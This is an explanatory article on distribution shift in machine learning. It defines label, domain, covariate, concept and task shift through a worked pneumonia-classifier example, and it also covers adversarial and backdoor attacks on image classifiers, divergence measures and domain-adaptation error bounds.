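# Distribution shift: label, domain and task shift, and joint shift from several sources

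## How training data and later data can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was trained on and the data it is later used on. For example, a model trained to read chest X-rays at one hospital may be used at another with newer scanners and sicker patients, or a spam filter built on last year's mail may be used on this year's. Models tend to make more mistakes after such a change, sometimes a few more and sometimes so many that they are useless. Shifts also tend to occur together. The new hospital differs in both its scanners and its patients, and two attackers may independently tamper with the same training data. An important question is therefore whether several shifts at once do more harm than the same shifts occurring separately.

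### Features, labels and one shared distribution

Most of the models discussed here are classifiers. A classifier takes an example's observable features, x, and returns one answer from a fixed list. The correct answer is the label, y. For the X-ray program, x is the image and y is the diagnosis. Training a classifier means searching for a rule that makes few mistakes on examples that people have already labeled.

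The average loss on the training examples is the empirical risk. Developers care about the risk, which is the average loss over all the data the model could be given. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, presents training as a way to lower the risk by lowering the empirical risk. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has data for the whole population. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy, which is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count the model's mistakes on them.

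That works if every example, in training and later, is drawn independently from the same distribution P(x,y), which gives a probability to each combination of features x and label y. Such examples are called i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed". Distribution shift means that the examples are not identically distributed. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a difference between the joint distribution of x and y in the training data and the one in the target data.

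A held-out test gives no warning of this, because the held-out examples also come from the training distribution. The textbook describes a startup that wanted to develop a blood test for a disease of older men. It had blood from patients, and it asked students on a university campus to donate blood as healthy controls. A classifier could have told the two groups apart with near-perfect accuracy, but it would have relied on differences in age, hormone levels and diet rather than on the disease. Held-out samples from the same patients and students would have shown the same high accuracy. The story is only a recollection about an unnamed company, but the mechanism is clear.

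### The pneumonia example

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) open *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* with an imagined pneumonia predictor. In its training data, 0.1% of patients are sick. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. They ask whether the predictor is still accurate and how many patients are really ill.

A cut-down version with rounder numbers makes such questions easy to work through. An X-ray either shows a certain mark (x=1) or does not (x=0), and a patient either has pneumonia (y=1) or does not (y=0). In the training distribution 20% of patients are sick. Of the sick, 80% show the mark; of the well, 10% do. That fixes the share of patients in every cell:

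| | Sick (y=1) | Well (y=0) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark (x=1) | 16% | 8% | 24% |
| No mark (x=0) | 4% | 72% | 76% |
| All | 20% | 80% | 100% |

The rule "mark means sick" is wrong for the 4% of patients who are sick but have no mark and the 8% who are well but have one, a total of 12%. No other rule based only on the mark has a lower error rate. Calling every patient well would be wrong for 20%.

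There are two orders in which to build the table. One can start from the patient, sick or well, and then ask what the image looks like, or start from the image and then ask about the patient:

P(x,y) = P(y)P(x|y) = P(x)P(y|x)

For the top left cell, the patient-first order gives 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The image-first order gives 0.24 × 2/3 = 0.16, because two thirds of the patients with a mark are sick, compared with 1 in 19 of those without one. Both equations hold for any distribution. They are useful because they split the distribution into different parts, and someone who knows something about the world may have reason to think that one part has changed and another has not. Roughly, label shift means that the proportions of the labels have changed, domain shift means that the look of the features has changed, and task shift means that the labels themselves have changed.

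### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Data from a new setting usually arrive without labels. The hospital has January's images immediately, but confirmed diagnoses come later or not at all. It would therefore be useful to judge how well the program is working from the images alone.

Images alone cannot show how often the rule errs unless we assume that something has stayed fixed. The textbook illustrates this with a world in which all cats become "dogs" overnight and all dogs become "cats", while the photographs stay the same. Swapping the sick and well columns in the table above makes the same kind of change. The mark still appears on 24% of images, but the rule now errs on 88% of patients instead of 12%. Collecting more images does not help, because both worlds produce the same images in the same proportions. If P(x) is known but P(y|x) can be anything, the rule's error can lie anywhere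 from 0% to 100%.

Mild changes in what a medical finding indicates are fairly common, although diagnoses do not swap overnight. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, gives the example of patchy "ground-glass" areas on a chest X-ray, which doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

The same difficulty arises even when labels keep their meaning. Suppose the hospital finds the mark on 45% of images, up from 24%. There may be an outbreak, with sick and well patients each looking just as they did before (label shift). The share of sick patients must then be 50%, since 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45, and the rule errs on 15% of images. Or the clinic may now receive a different mix of images, with a mark indicating the same two-in-three chance of illness as before. This is covariate shift, in which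 P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. About 33% of patients are then sick, and the rule errs on about 17.9% of images. The training data and the new images are identical in the two cases, so no analysis of them can determine which shift occurred.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, construct an example of this kind with bell-shaped distributions. They also prove in general that, given the full training distribution and the target's P(x), an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target can be determined if and only if one's assumptions leave only one possible P(y|x) there. So no single method of estimating accuracy without labels works for every kind of shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, similarly argues that with features but no labels from the target, one cannot meaningfully predict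 the labels, or even their distribution, without assuming something about the shift.

An assumption can also be too weak to help. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with points spaced evenly along a line. The training data are the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target data are the even-numbered points, all with label 1. No point changes its label, so P(y|x) is formally fixed, and the spacing can be arbitrarily fine, so the two sets of inputs lie very close together. Yet if the learner can only choose a cut-off along the line, the cut-off that is perfect in training is wrong on nearly all of the target data. The learner fails because it has never seen any of the target points, though Ben-David and colleagues note that giving those points a tiny probability in training would not solve the problem. The pneumonia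 example avoids this problem because x has only two values and both are common in training, whereas real X-rays never repeat exactly.

The argument also applies to newer methods. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a list of plausible answers, long enough to include the right one at a specified rate within every class. They construct two target distributions that are indistinguishable without target labels, however many unlabelled inputs are collected, but that require lists of different lengths. A method that uses no target labels and achieves the specified rate on both distributions must return needlessly long lists on one of them. Target labels solve this problem, but with equal numbers of labels per class, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the error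 tolerated in the cut-offs for the lists, so halving the error takes four times as many labels.

Estimation without labels can still work in some cases. Under pure label shift, Lipton and colleagues can recover the new share of each label from the classifier's outputs, provided that its confusion matrix is known and invertible and that training included every label the target contains. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy by counting the target inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold set on training-domain data. Across their benchmarks, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones, though they note that it must fail on some shifts. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an unchanged P(y|x) as the common assumption of methods for estimating performance. That assumption may be reasonable in a given clinic, but justifying it requires knowledge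 of the clinic, because the unlabelled images are also consistent with P(y|x) having changed.

### Deliberate changes

Attackers can also cause shifts without changing the training data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute (NIST, 2025) defines an adversarial example as an input modified at test time to make the model err. Often the change is too slight for a person to notice. In the pneumonia example, an attacker could crudely erase the mark from half of the sick patients' X-rays that show one. The mark would then appear on 40% of the sick patients' X-rays instead of 80%, and the rule would err on 20% of patients.

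In a backdoor attack, the attacker uses the training data to plant a hidden rule that a pattern called the trigger activates later. NIST credits the first such attack, BadNets, to Gu and colleagues in 2017. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. The attacker must therefore alter both the training data and the test inputs, and according to NIST, no other attack in the literature requires this.

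The poison rate measures the size of a backdoor attack. It is the share of the attacker's contributed examples that carry the trigger. An attacker who supplies 1,000 X-rays and puts a white square on 100 of them has a poison rate of 10%. If the hospital mixes these with 9,000 honest images, only 1% of the whole training set carries the square. The two figures are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model gives the attacker's chosen label, and it should be compared with the share that would get that label without the attack. If the chosen label is "well" and the attacker puts the square on X-rays of sick patients, the honest rule already labels 20% of them "well" because they have no mark, so a success rate of 20% would not show that the attack had worked. Clean accuracy is accuracy on untampered inputs, and it can stay high even when the backdoor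 works perfectly.

Detecting backdoors also depends on assumptions. NIST reports a result of Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the data.

### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about joint shifts comes from theory, controlled experiments, factorial benchmarks and field data, and these do not support the same sort of conclusion.

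A theorem shows what must or can happen under stated conditions, and only a theorem can show that no method could succeed. It doesn't show how often those outcomes occur in practice, and Han and colleagues say that their worst case is not a claim about every deployment.

In a controlled experiment, researchers make the change themselves, so they know its cause and size. Many of the benchmarks that Mohseni and colleagues list are of this type. ImageNet-C, for instance, consists of corrupted versions of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Other researchers resample a test set until its labels occur in the proportions they want. However, these changes may not be realistic. For example, blur added by a program may not resemble the blur from a cheap scanner.

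Most experiments of this sort vary one thing at a time, so they don't measure the harm from shifts that occur together. A factorial benchmark tests every combination, which for two shifts means neither, each one alone, and both. The single-shift results are needed to calculate a baseline for the combined loss. If one shift alone lowers accuracy by 3 points and the other alone lowers it by 5, the additive baseline for the pair is a loss of 8 points. A measured loss of 14 points would mean that the combination does extra harm.

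Field data come from models deployed in settings such as hospitals, markets and inboxes. They show which shifts occur together in practice and how much damage they do, which laboratory experiments cannot show. But field data usually lack conditions in which only one shift occurs, so the effects of each shift are often harder to separate than in an experiment. For example, if a hospital changes its scanners in the same month that its patient population changes, there is no record of how the model would have performed on the new patients with the old scanners.

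## Definitions of label, domain and task shift

Separating the effects of new scanners and new patients requires specifying what each changes in the distribution P(x,y). Researchers commonly distinguish five kinds of shift.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In the pneumonia clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | The share of each label, P(y) | The features within each label, P(x given y) | An outbreak raises the share of sick patients |
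| Domain shift | The features within a label, P(x given y) | The meaning of the labels and, in the pure case, P(y) | A new scanner puts the mark on more well patients' images |
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, P(x) | The labels given the features, P(y given x) | More images show the mark, and each mark is as likely as before to mean illness |
| Concept shift | The labels given the features, P(y given x) | In the pure case, P(x) | The same mark now points to a different diagnosis |
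| Task shift | The set of labels, or what they mean | Often P(x), but not necessarily | The program must now predict who needs admission |

Label, covariate and concept shift are conditions on probabilities, which someone with enough labelled data could check. Domain and task shift describe events in the world, and one event can fit more than one row of the table. When doctors began to read ground-glass patches as COVID-19 pneumonia, the correct label for the same features changed (concept shift), and the new label was not in the earlier set of labels (task shift).

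### The pneumonia rule under each shift

The rule "mark means sick" misses 20% of sick patients and flags 10% of well patients. It is wrong for 12% of patients in training and for 15% under label shift, when the outbreak makes half of the patients sick.

For domain shift, suppose instead that 20% of patients are sick, as in training, but a new scanner produces the mark in 30% of healthy patients. The rule then misclassifies 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 28% of patients.

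In an example of task shift, the patients and images stay the same, but the hospital now wants to know who needs admission, which is a random half of the sick. 8% of patients both show the mark and need admission. The rule wrongly flags another 16% who show the mark but don't need admission, and it misses the 2% who need admission but don't show the mark. Its error rate is 18%, although P(x) has not changed.

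The next table adds the covariate shift and the overnight swap of diagnoses from the earlier examples. Its last column gives the error of the best rule that uses only the mark.

| | Patients with the label | Images with the mark | Error of the old rule | Error of the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 20% | 24% | 12% | 12% |
| Label shift (outbreak) | 50% | 45% | 15% | 15% |
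| Covariate shift (more marks) | 33% | 45% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Domain shift (new scanner) | 20% | 40% | 28% | 20% |
| Task shift (admission) | 10% | 24% | 18% | 10% |
| Concept shift (diagnoses swap) | 80% | 24% | 88% | 12% |

Retraining would not help during the outbreak, because the old rule is still the best one. Its error has risen only because it misses sick patients more often than it flags patients who are well, and there are now more sick patients. With the new scanner, only 40% of the patients who show the mark are sick, so calling everyone well would beat the old rule. For admission, predicting that nobody needs it would also beat the old rule, as it would be wrong for only 10% of patients.

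The error rate alone is therefore not a reliable measure of whether a model still suits its data. If the share of sick patients fell to 5%, the old rule's error rate would also fall, to 10.5%, but calling every patient well would be wrong for only 5% of patients. The old rule is best only when between about 11% and 82% of patients are sick.

These figures can't be used to rank the kinds of shift by harm, because the size of each change was arbitrary. A scanner that marked 12% of the well instead of 30% would add only 1.6 points to the error.

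### How the recorded features affect the classification

Many researchers, including Datta and Shadbolt (2022) in *Interpolating Compressed Parameter Subspaces*, treat domain shift as a case of covariate shift. The new scanner does not fit that description because it changes P(y|x), lowering the chance that a patient with the mark is sick from two thirds to two fifths.

This would be covariate shift if the program's input included which scanner took each image. Suppose the training hospital already used the new scanner for a tenth of its patients, whether or not they were ill. A patient with a mark on an image from the old scanner then has a two-in-three chance of being ill, and a patient with a mark on an image from the new one has a two-in-five chance. These chances stay the same after the hospital replaces all its old scanners, and only the mix of marks and scanners changes.

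The same thing happens with text. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of over 400 papers on language models and similar programs, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) give the example of the phrase "it doesn't run", which can be a complaint about software or praise for mascara. If the input is only the phrase, P(y|x) changes from one product to the other. If the input also names the product, the change is a covariate shift, or possibly no shift if both products appear in training and in testing. Hupkes and colleagues say that researchers commonly assume a change of domain is a covariate shift. The review follows this convention when the task stays the same, though Hupkes and colleagues note that such a change may also alter the labels.

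Extra information can also turn a more complicated change into a label shift. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) adds a "nuisance" label z, a second property that affects the features and is correlated with y because a hidden cause, such as the hospital's location, influences both. The share of each (y,z) pair may change, but the distribution of features within each pair stays fixed. For example, z could be the scanner. If one hospital sends half of its well patients to each machine and another sends all of them to the old machine, the mark appears in 20% of well patients at the first hospital and 10% at the second. P(x|y) differs between the hospitals, so this is not a label shift in y, but it is a label shift in the pair (y,z).

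So a claim about the kind of shift holds only for a stated choice of x and y. Two researchers who study the same pair of hospitals can disagree about the kind of shift because only one of them has a record of the scanners.

### Three meanings of "label shift"

The standard definition of label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed, as in the outbreak. Lipton and colleagues use the term this way, as do Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), who propose a broader model in which the labels and a few features shift together. *RLSbench* (2023), a large comparison of methods for adapting models to new data, uses "relaxed label shift" for cases in which P(x|y) may change along with P(y).

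Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(y|x) with P(x) fixed, and they note that others call this concept shift. By their definitions, the outbreak is a full shift rather than a label shift, because both P(x) and P(y|x) change. The share of images with the mark rises from 24% to 45%, and the chance that a marked patient is sick rises from 67% to 89%.

They also count changes of task as label shift. The same sentence might be labelled negative for sentiment and positive for toxicity. In a more extreme case, the labels themselves change, as when a model trained to predict the next word has to name parts of speech. The admission example is a label shift in this sense but not in the standard one, because the mark appears on 10% of those who are well but on about 18% of patients who do not need admission.

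Testing a model on such a shift is awkward because, as Hupkes and colleagues point out, when the same example has contradictory labels in training and testing, it is unclear which answer counts as good generalisation. Researchers usually either train the model further on the new task or add an indicator of the task to the input. Prompting a language model is a way of adding an indicator, since the user states the task in words. In the clinic, the question "Does this patient need admission?" would become part of x, so two different answers about one image would no longer be contradictory.

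The third meaning comes from work on attacks. In *Parameter Adaptation for Joint Distribution Shifts*, Datta (2022) refers to "label shift (in the form of adversarial attacks)" and contrasts it with domain shift. Four months later, Datta revised the paper as *Learn2Weight* (2022), whose abstract omits the term. Datta and Shadbolt also count adversarial and backdoor attacks as label shift.

When the attacker erases the mark from half of the marked sick patients' X-rays, the result is not label shift in the standard sense. The share of sick patients is still 20%, so P(y) has not changed, but P(x|y) has, because fewer of the sick patients' X-rays now show the mark. The attack does not meet Hupkes and colleagues' definition either, because the share of images with the mark falls from 24% to 16%.

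The confusion could lead a hospital to underestimate how many patients are sick. If it saw the mark on 16% of images and assumed standard label shift, it would solve 0.80p + 0.10(1 − p) = 0.16 for the share of sick patients, p, and get 8.6%, when the true figure was still 20%.

The attack sense nonetheless has a basis, because features and labels no longer match as they did in training. The attack raises the share of sick patients among those without the mark from 1 in 19 to 1 in 7. Attackers also try to change the features as little as possible, so to a reader who overlooks the edit, only the model's output seems to have changed. Datta describes an insurer's model that estimates patients' risk of abusing opioids from their histories. A physician might change the model's estimate from "high" to "low" by replacing "alcohol abuse" with "alcohol dependence".

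However, only the model's answer has changed, and the patient's actual risk is the same. Datta and Shadbolt define label shift as a different label with as small a change in the features as possible, but they also say that the perturbations are small enough to leave the true labels unchanged. The "label" that shifts in an adversarial attack is therefore the model's prediction.

The term suits backdoor attacks better, because the attacker does rewrite labels in the training data. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 X-rays in a training set have a white square. All 100 come from sick patients, but the attacker has relabelled them "well". This lowers the share of images labelled "sick" from 20% to 19%, a small change in P(y). More importantly, every training image with a square is now labelled "well". If the attacker later puts the square only on X-rays of sick patients, the correct label for every image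 with a square will be "sick". P(y|x) has reversed for those images, which is concept shift.

Grouping the two attacks together might still be useful if the same defences worked against both, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Datta and Shadbolt trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured accuracy against the true labels under each kind of change. The rows below give results for adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, and for two models that each average the weights of three networks.

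| Defence | Clean images | Adversarial attack | Backdoor attack | Painting-like style | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 55.1% | 50.0% | 37.2% | 40.0% | 40.8% |
| Average of networks trained on stylised images | 57.5% | 50.6% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 26.1% |
| Average of networks trained on backdoored images | 55.3% | 47.7% | 55.3% | 23.9% | 28.2% |

The average of backdoored networks fits the grouping because it did well against both attacks and badly on both changes of appearance. For the other two defences, accuracy under the backdoor attack was closer to that on the restyled and rotated images than to that under the adversarial attack. This pattern is weak, because the backdoor test used only three cases and the results under adversarial training had a standard deviation of 22 points. Datta and Shadbolt also cite Weng and colleagues (2020), who found that a defence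 against one of these attacks can make a model more vulnerable to the other.

### Task shift in experiments

Datta and Shadbolt divide task shift according to whether the broad labels stay the same. They use CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes of photographs fall into 20 broad groups. One task uses beavers as the aquatic mammals and orchids as the flowers, while another uses dolphins and poppies. They call this label-shared task shift because the model chooses from the same five broad labels in both tasks. If the labels are not shared, the model might have to tell household devices from insects instead.

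By the definitions in the table at the start, label-shared task shift is a domain shift, because "aquatic mammal" still means the same thing and only the animals in the pictures have changed. A model that has learned something general about aquatic mammals may recognise a dolphin as one after seeing only beavers, but it can't predict a new label such as "insect" until an output for that label is added.

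Datta and Shadbolt trained three small networks in parallel, one for each of three tasks with the same five broad labels. They added a penalty that kept the networks' weights similar. Then they blended images from the three tasks pixel by pixel, in various proportions, and tested whether some mixture of the three sets of weights could classify the blends. The best mixture averaged 53.4% accuracy with the penalty and 38.2% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. A plain average of the three sets of weights reached 33.4% with the penalty and 28.5% without it.

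Datta and Shadbolt obtained the 53.4% by choosing the mixture with the lowest loss on each blend, which requires the correct labels, so a user could not expect that figure in practice. Without labels, the plain average is the fairer guide, and there the penalty added about 5 points. They also trained with a single random seed and stopped early to save computing time, so small differences may not mean much.

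They also report accuracy above chance on tasks that none of the three networks had trained on, even when the broad labels were new. They suggest that learned features carry over to new kinds of animal within a familiar group. They suggest a different explanation for wholly new labels, which is that the range of possible mixtures is so large that some fit the task without any training for it. If so, the result on new labels is not evidence that the networks had learned anything useful for those labels.

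Another experiment presented the tasks one after another, which often makes a network forget what it learned earlier. A hypernetwork, which is a network that produces the weights of another network, learned CIFAR-10 and then five sets of ten classes from CIFAR-100. At the end, its accuracy averaged 62.6% over the six tasks with a similar penalty on the weights and 60.2% without it. Networks trained from scratch on each task averaged 68.0%.

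Datta and Shadbolt's figures suggest that the hypernetwork with the penalty finished ahead because it had learned each task better to begin with, although they describe this as reduced forgetting. Between learning a task and the end of the experiment, accuracy fell by an average of 3.5 points with the penalty and 2.1 points without it. These averages are rough, since the two measurements should be the same for the last task, which no further training follows, yet they differ by 3.2 points with the penalty and 2.5 without.

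### Causes and stages

Some of the disagreement over "label shift" arises because people classify shifts in two ways, by which part of the distribution changes and by what caused the change. Calling an adversarial attack a label shift confuses the two, because the attack is a cause, whereas label shift is a change in one part of the distribution, P(y).

Hupkes and colleagues keep these apart. Besides the kind of shift, they record how the researchers obtained the shifted data:

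- The data sets may differ naturally, for example because they come from different periods or different annotators.
- The researchers may split one natural data set in an artificial way, such as by putting all the long sentences in the test set.
- They may generate one of the two data sets, for example by writing test sentences that defeat a shortcut they expect the model to use.
- They may generate all of the data.

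With each item down this list, researchers have more control over what changes and can identify the cause of a failure more precisely.

A separate entry records where in the model's development the shift occurs. Developers often train a language model on a large general body of text (pretraining) and then on a smaller set for a particular task (fine-tuning). The data can differ between pretraining and fine-tuning, between fine-tuning and testing, or both. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "multiple shifts" for studies of shifts between several of these distributions. The term covers two covariate shifts in succession as well as a covariate shift followed by a label shift in their sense, so readers can't tell from the term which parts of the distribution changed.

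Attacks are easier to describe with these separate entries. The erased marks, for example, are an attacker's change to P(x|y) at test time.

For many studies, nobody can tell which kind of shift is present. Hupkes and colleagues found many papers in which the researchers assumed, without checking, that the test data differed from the training data. Sometimes the researchers could not check because the developers had not published the training data. Hupkes and colleagues call these "assumed shifts". A poor test result in such a study may be due to a shift or to a harder test.

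### Definitions of joint shift

Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, study several attackers who tamper with one training set. They define distribution shift as "a divergence between 2 distributions of features with respect to their labels". Shifts vary by source, such as domain, task or label shift, and within a source, such as when there are several domains or several backdoor triggers. A joint shift is one "attributed to multiple sources and/or variations per source".

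"Source" here means a kind of shift. One hundred attackers who each plant a trigger therefore count as one source with one hundred variations, and a single attacker who combines a trigger with an adversarial perturbation counts as two sources. If "source" instead meant a distinct cause of change, such as one attacker, the first case would have one hundred sources and the second would have one. Both cases are joint shifts by Datta and Shadbolt's definition, but a statement that harm grows with the number of sources would mean different things under the two conventions.

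An appendix to their paper on parameter subspaces defines shift more formally. An altered input is a weighted blend of an original input x₀ and inputs from one or more target distributions. With one target, the blend is x̂ = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₀, where α sets the strength of the change. They call the shift disjoint when there is one target and joint when there are several. The appendix also describes a joint shift as a change in both P(x) and P(y|x).

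These two definitions can disagree. The outbreak has a single cause and a single target distribution, so it is disjoint if we count targets. But it changes both P(x) and P(y|x), as the figures above show, so it is joint if we count the changed parts of the distribution. If we instead split the distribution into P(y) and P(x|y), only P(y) changes and the shift is not joint. The second definition therefore has to specify which split it uses.

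The phrase "with respect to their labels" is similarly ambiguous. To explain why backdoors fail when there are several attackers, the earlier paper *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (2021) compares the features that one attacker supplies with the features that all contributors supply, "with respect to a class". That suggests comparing P(x|y) before and after, within each label. On this reading, the outbreak is not a distribution shift, because sick people and well people each look as they did before. It counts as one only if the comparison also covers how common each label is.

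## Measuring shift as a divergence between features, label by label

A divergence is a number that measures how far apart two distributions are. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Datta and Shadbolt define a distribution shift as a divergence but don't specify a formula, and the choice of formula affects both the size of the divergence and which differences it can detect.

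The best-known formula is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the training distribution and Q for the target distribution, it is

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x,y) ln [Q(x,y) / P(x,y)]

The divergence is a sum over every combination of features and label. Each term is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the combination's probability in the target to its probability in training, weighted by its probability in the target. The unit is the nat. Imagine an observer who knows both distributions and watches patients arrive from the target without knowing which distribution they come from. If the divergence is 0.3 nats, the observer's odds in favour of the target will typically have grown by a factor of e³, about 20, after ten patients.

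KL divergence usually changes when P and Q are swapped. It is also infinite if the target contains anything that had zero probability in training, such as the label "COVID-19 pneumonia" for a model trained before 2020. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) uses two other measures alongside it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with a mixture of the two, so it stays finite. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event.

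### The chain rule

KL divergence has the advantage that it splits neatly by label. Both distributions factor in the patient-first order, Q(x,y) = Q(y)Q(x|y) and P(x,y) = P(y)P(x|y). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

ln [Q(x,y) / P(x,y)] = ln [Q(y) / P(y)] + ln [Q(x|y) / P(x|y)]

Averaging both sides over the target gives the chain rule:

KL(Q(x,y)‖P(x,y)) = KL(Q(y)‖P(y)) + Σ Q(y) KL(Q(x|y)‖P(x|y))

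The term KL(Q(y)‖P(y)) measures the change in the label shares. The sum over labels measures the change in the features within each label, giving more weight to labels that are common in the target. The sum is zero under pure label shift, and the label term is zero under pure domain shift.

Suppose the outbreak and the new scanner reach the pneumonia clinic together. Half of the patients are now sick, and 30% of the well show the mark, up from 10%. The share of sick patients with the mark is still 80%. The calculation is:

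- Label shares: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) = 0.223
- Features of the well: 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.154
- Features of the sick: 0

The well make up half of the target, so the total is 0.223 + 0.5 × 0.154 = 0.223 + 0.077 = 0.300 nats.

The share of the change due to label shift is defined only once an order for the chain rule is chosen. In the label-first order, label shift appears to account for three quarters of the 0.300 nats. The image-first order, which uses P(x) and P(y|x), is equally valid and splits the same total into 0.220 for the mix of images and 0.080 for the labels given the images, so covariate shift appears to account for nearly three quarters.

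The terms of the chain rule always add up, but the divergences of two shifts measured on separate occasions need not. The outbreak alone gives 0.223 nats. The new scanner alone gives 0.8 × 0.154 = 0.123, for a sum of 0.346. The combination comes to less because the scanner alters only the images of the well, and during an outbreak there are fewer of them. (Whether the losses in accuracy add up is a separate question.)

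### What a comparison of features misses

A hospital without diagnoses for January can compare only the images with those from training. Imagine that pneumonia becomes rarer while a faulty scanner makes marks more common. Now 5% of patients are sick, and 21.05% of the well show the mark. The share of all images with the mark is

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.2105 = 0.24

which is what it was in training. The divergence between the features is zero by any formula. Yet the rule "mark means sick" now misses 1% of all patients and wrongly flags another 20%, so its error has risen from 12% to 21%. Only one marked patient in six is sick, compared with two in three before.

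The joint divergence does detect the change. It is 0.145 nats, with 0.094 from the label shares and 0.051 from the features within labels. The images also stayed the same in the overnight swap of diagnoses, but nobody expects such a swap, whereas here two ordinary changes cancel each other out. The cancellation has to be exact for the divergence between the features alone to be zero, and in real X-rays, with thousands of pixels, it would have to hold for every pattern in the image. An approximate cancellation is more plausible and could still make a serious shift look small.

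Someone who looked only at the features within each label would make the opposite mistake. *RLSbench* sets a condition on these features alone, requiring the largest divergence between P(x|y) and Q(x|y) for any label y to stay below a small limit while the label shares may change arbitrarily. During the outbreak that divergence is zero, even though the error rises from 12% to 15%.

Taking the largest value rather than the average can give rare labels more weight. If a scanner altered only the images of sick patients, and they were 5% of all patients, the chain rule would multiply the change by 0.05. The largest-value measure would count it in full, which may suit a hospital better, since sick patients are the ones it least wants to miss.

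### A bound on the target error

None of these numbers is an error rate. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) look for a divergence that bounds the target error and can be estimated without target labels. They reject KL divergence and the L1 distance (twice total variation) because nobody can estimate either accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. The L1 distance is also too strict for their purpose because it uses the largest difference in probability over all possible sets of inputs, including sets that no classifier under consideration could pick out.

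Their alternative depends on H, the collection of rules from which the learner can choose. Take any two rules in H and see how often they disagree about an input, in training and in the target. The HΔH-divergence is twice the largest gap between these two rates:

d = 2 max | Pr_train[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_target[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] |

where the maximum is over all pairs h and h′ in H. (For infinite collections it is strictly a supremum.) With only a mark to go on, there are four possible rules: mark means sick, mark means well, everyone is sick, and everyone is well. "Mark means sick" and "everyone is well" disagree on exactly the marked images. For the outbreak with the new scanner, these are 24% of images in training and 55% in the target. No pair has a larger gap, so d = 2 × 0.31 = 0.62.

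The bound is

target error ≤ training-domain error + d/2 + λ

where λ is the error of the best shared rule, meaning the lowest sum of training-domain and target errors that any one rule in H can achieve. The 2 in the definition and the half in the bound cancel. Datta, who uses the bound to explain an attack prepared on text from a similar domain, omits both and would call the divergence 0.31.

The proof compares the model with the best shared rule. On the target, the model can be wrong only where that rule is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most d/2 higher on the target than in training. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these limits gives the bound.

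In the clinic, the best shared rule is "mark means sick", with errors of 12% in training and 25% in the target, so λ is 37%. The bound is 12 + 31 + 37 = 80%, far above the actual target error of 25%. The model is the best shared rule, so the two never disagree, but the bound still includes 31 points for extra disagreement in the target and 24 for disagreement in training, which together make up the excess.

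To estimate this divergence, Ben-David and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell images from the two domains apart, which requires no diagnoses. The better it does, the larger the divergence. Here, the best classifier guesses "target" for images with a mark and "training" for the rest. It misclassifies 24% of the training images and 45% of the target images, so the divergence is 2 × (1 − 0.24 − 0.45) = 0.62, as before.

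A finite sample also requires an allowance for chance. The allowance depends on the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in H can label in every possible way. In the clinic example, the VC dimension is two. With 10,000 images from each domain and 95% confidence, the allowance would add 26 percentage points to the ceiling and raise it above 100%.

### Why the bound does not rank shifts

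The next table compares the measures for several versions of the clinic. "Cancelling changes" is the case with rarer illness and a faulty scanner.

| | KL, features only (nats) | KL, features and labels (nats) | d/2 | λ | Upper bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 0 | 0% | 24% | 36% | 12% |
| Outbreak | 0.105 | 0.223 | 21% | 27% | 60% | 15% |
| New scanner | 0.062 | 0.123 | 16% | 40% | 68% | 28% |
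| Outbreak and new scanner | 0.220 | 0.300 | 31% | 37% | 80% | 25% |
| Cancelling changes | 0 | 0.145 | 0% | 25% | 37% | 21% |

The outbreak has a much higher upper bound on its error than the cancelling changes (60% against 37%), but its actual error is lower (15% against 21%). This is consistent with the theorem, because both errors are below their bounds. An upper bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't determine how close the error comes to that limit. Proving that one shift does more harm than another would require a lower bound on the error from the first that exceeds the upper bound for the second.

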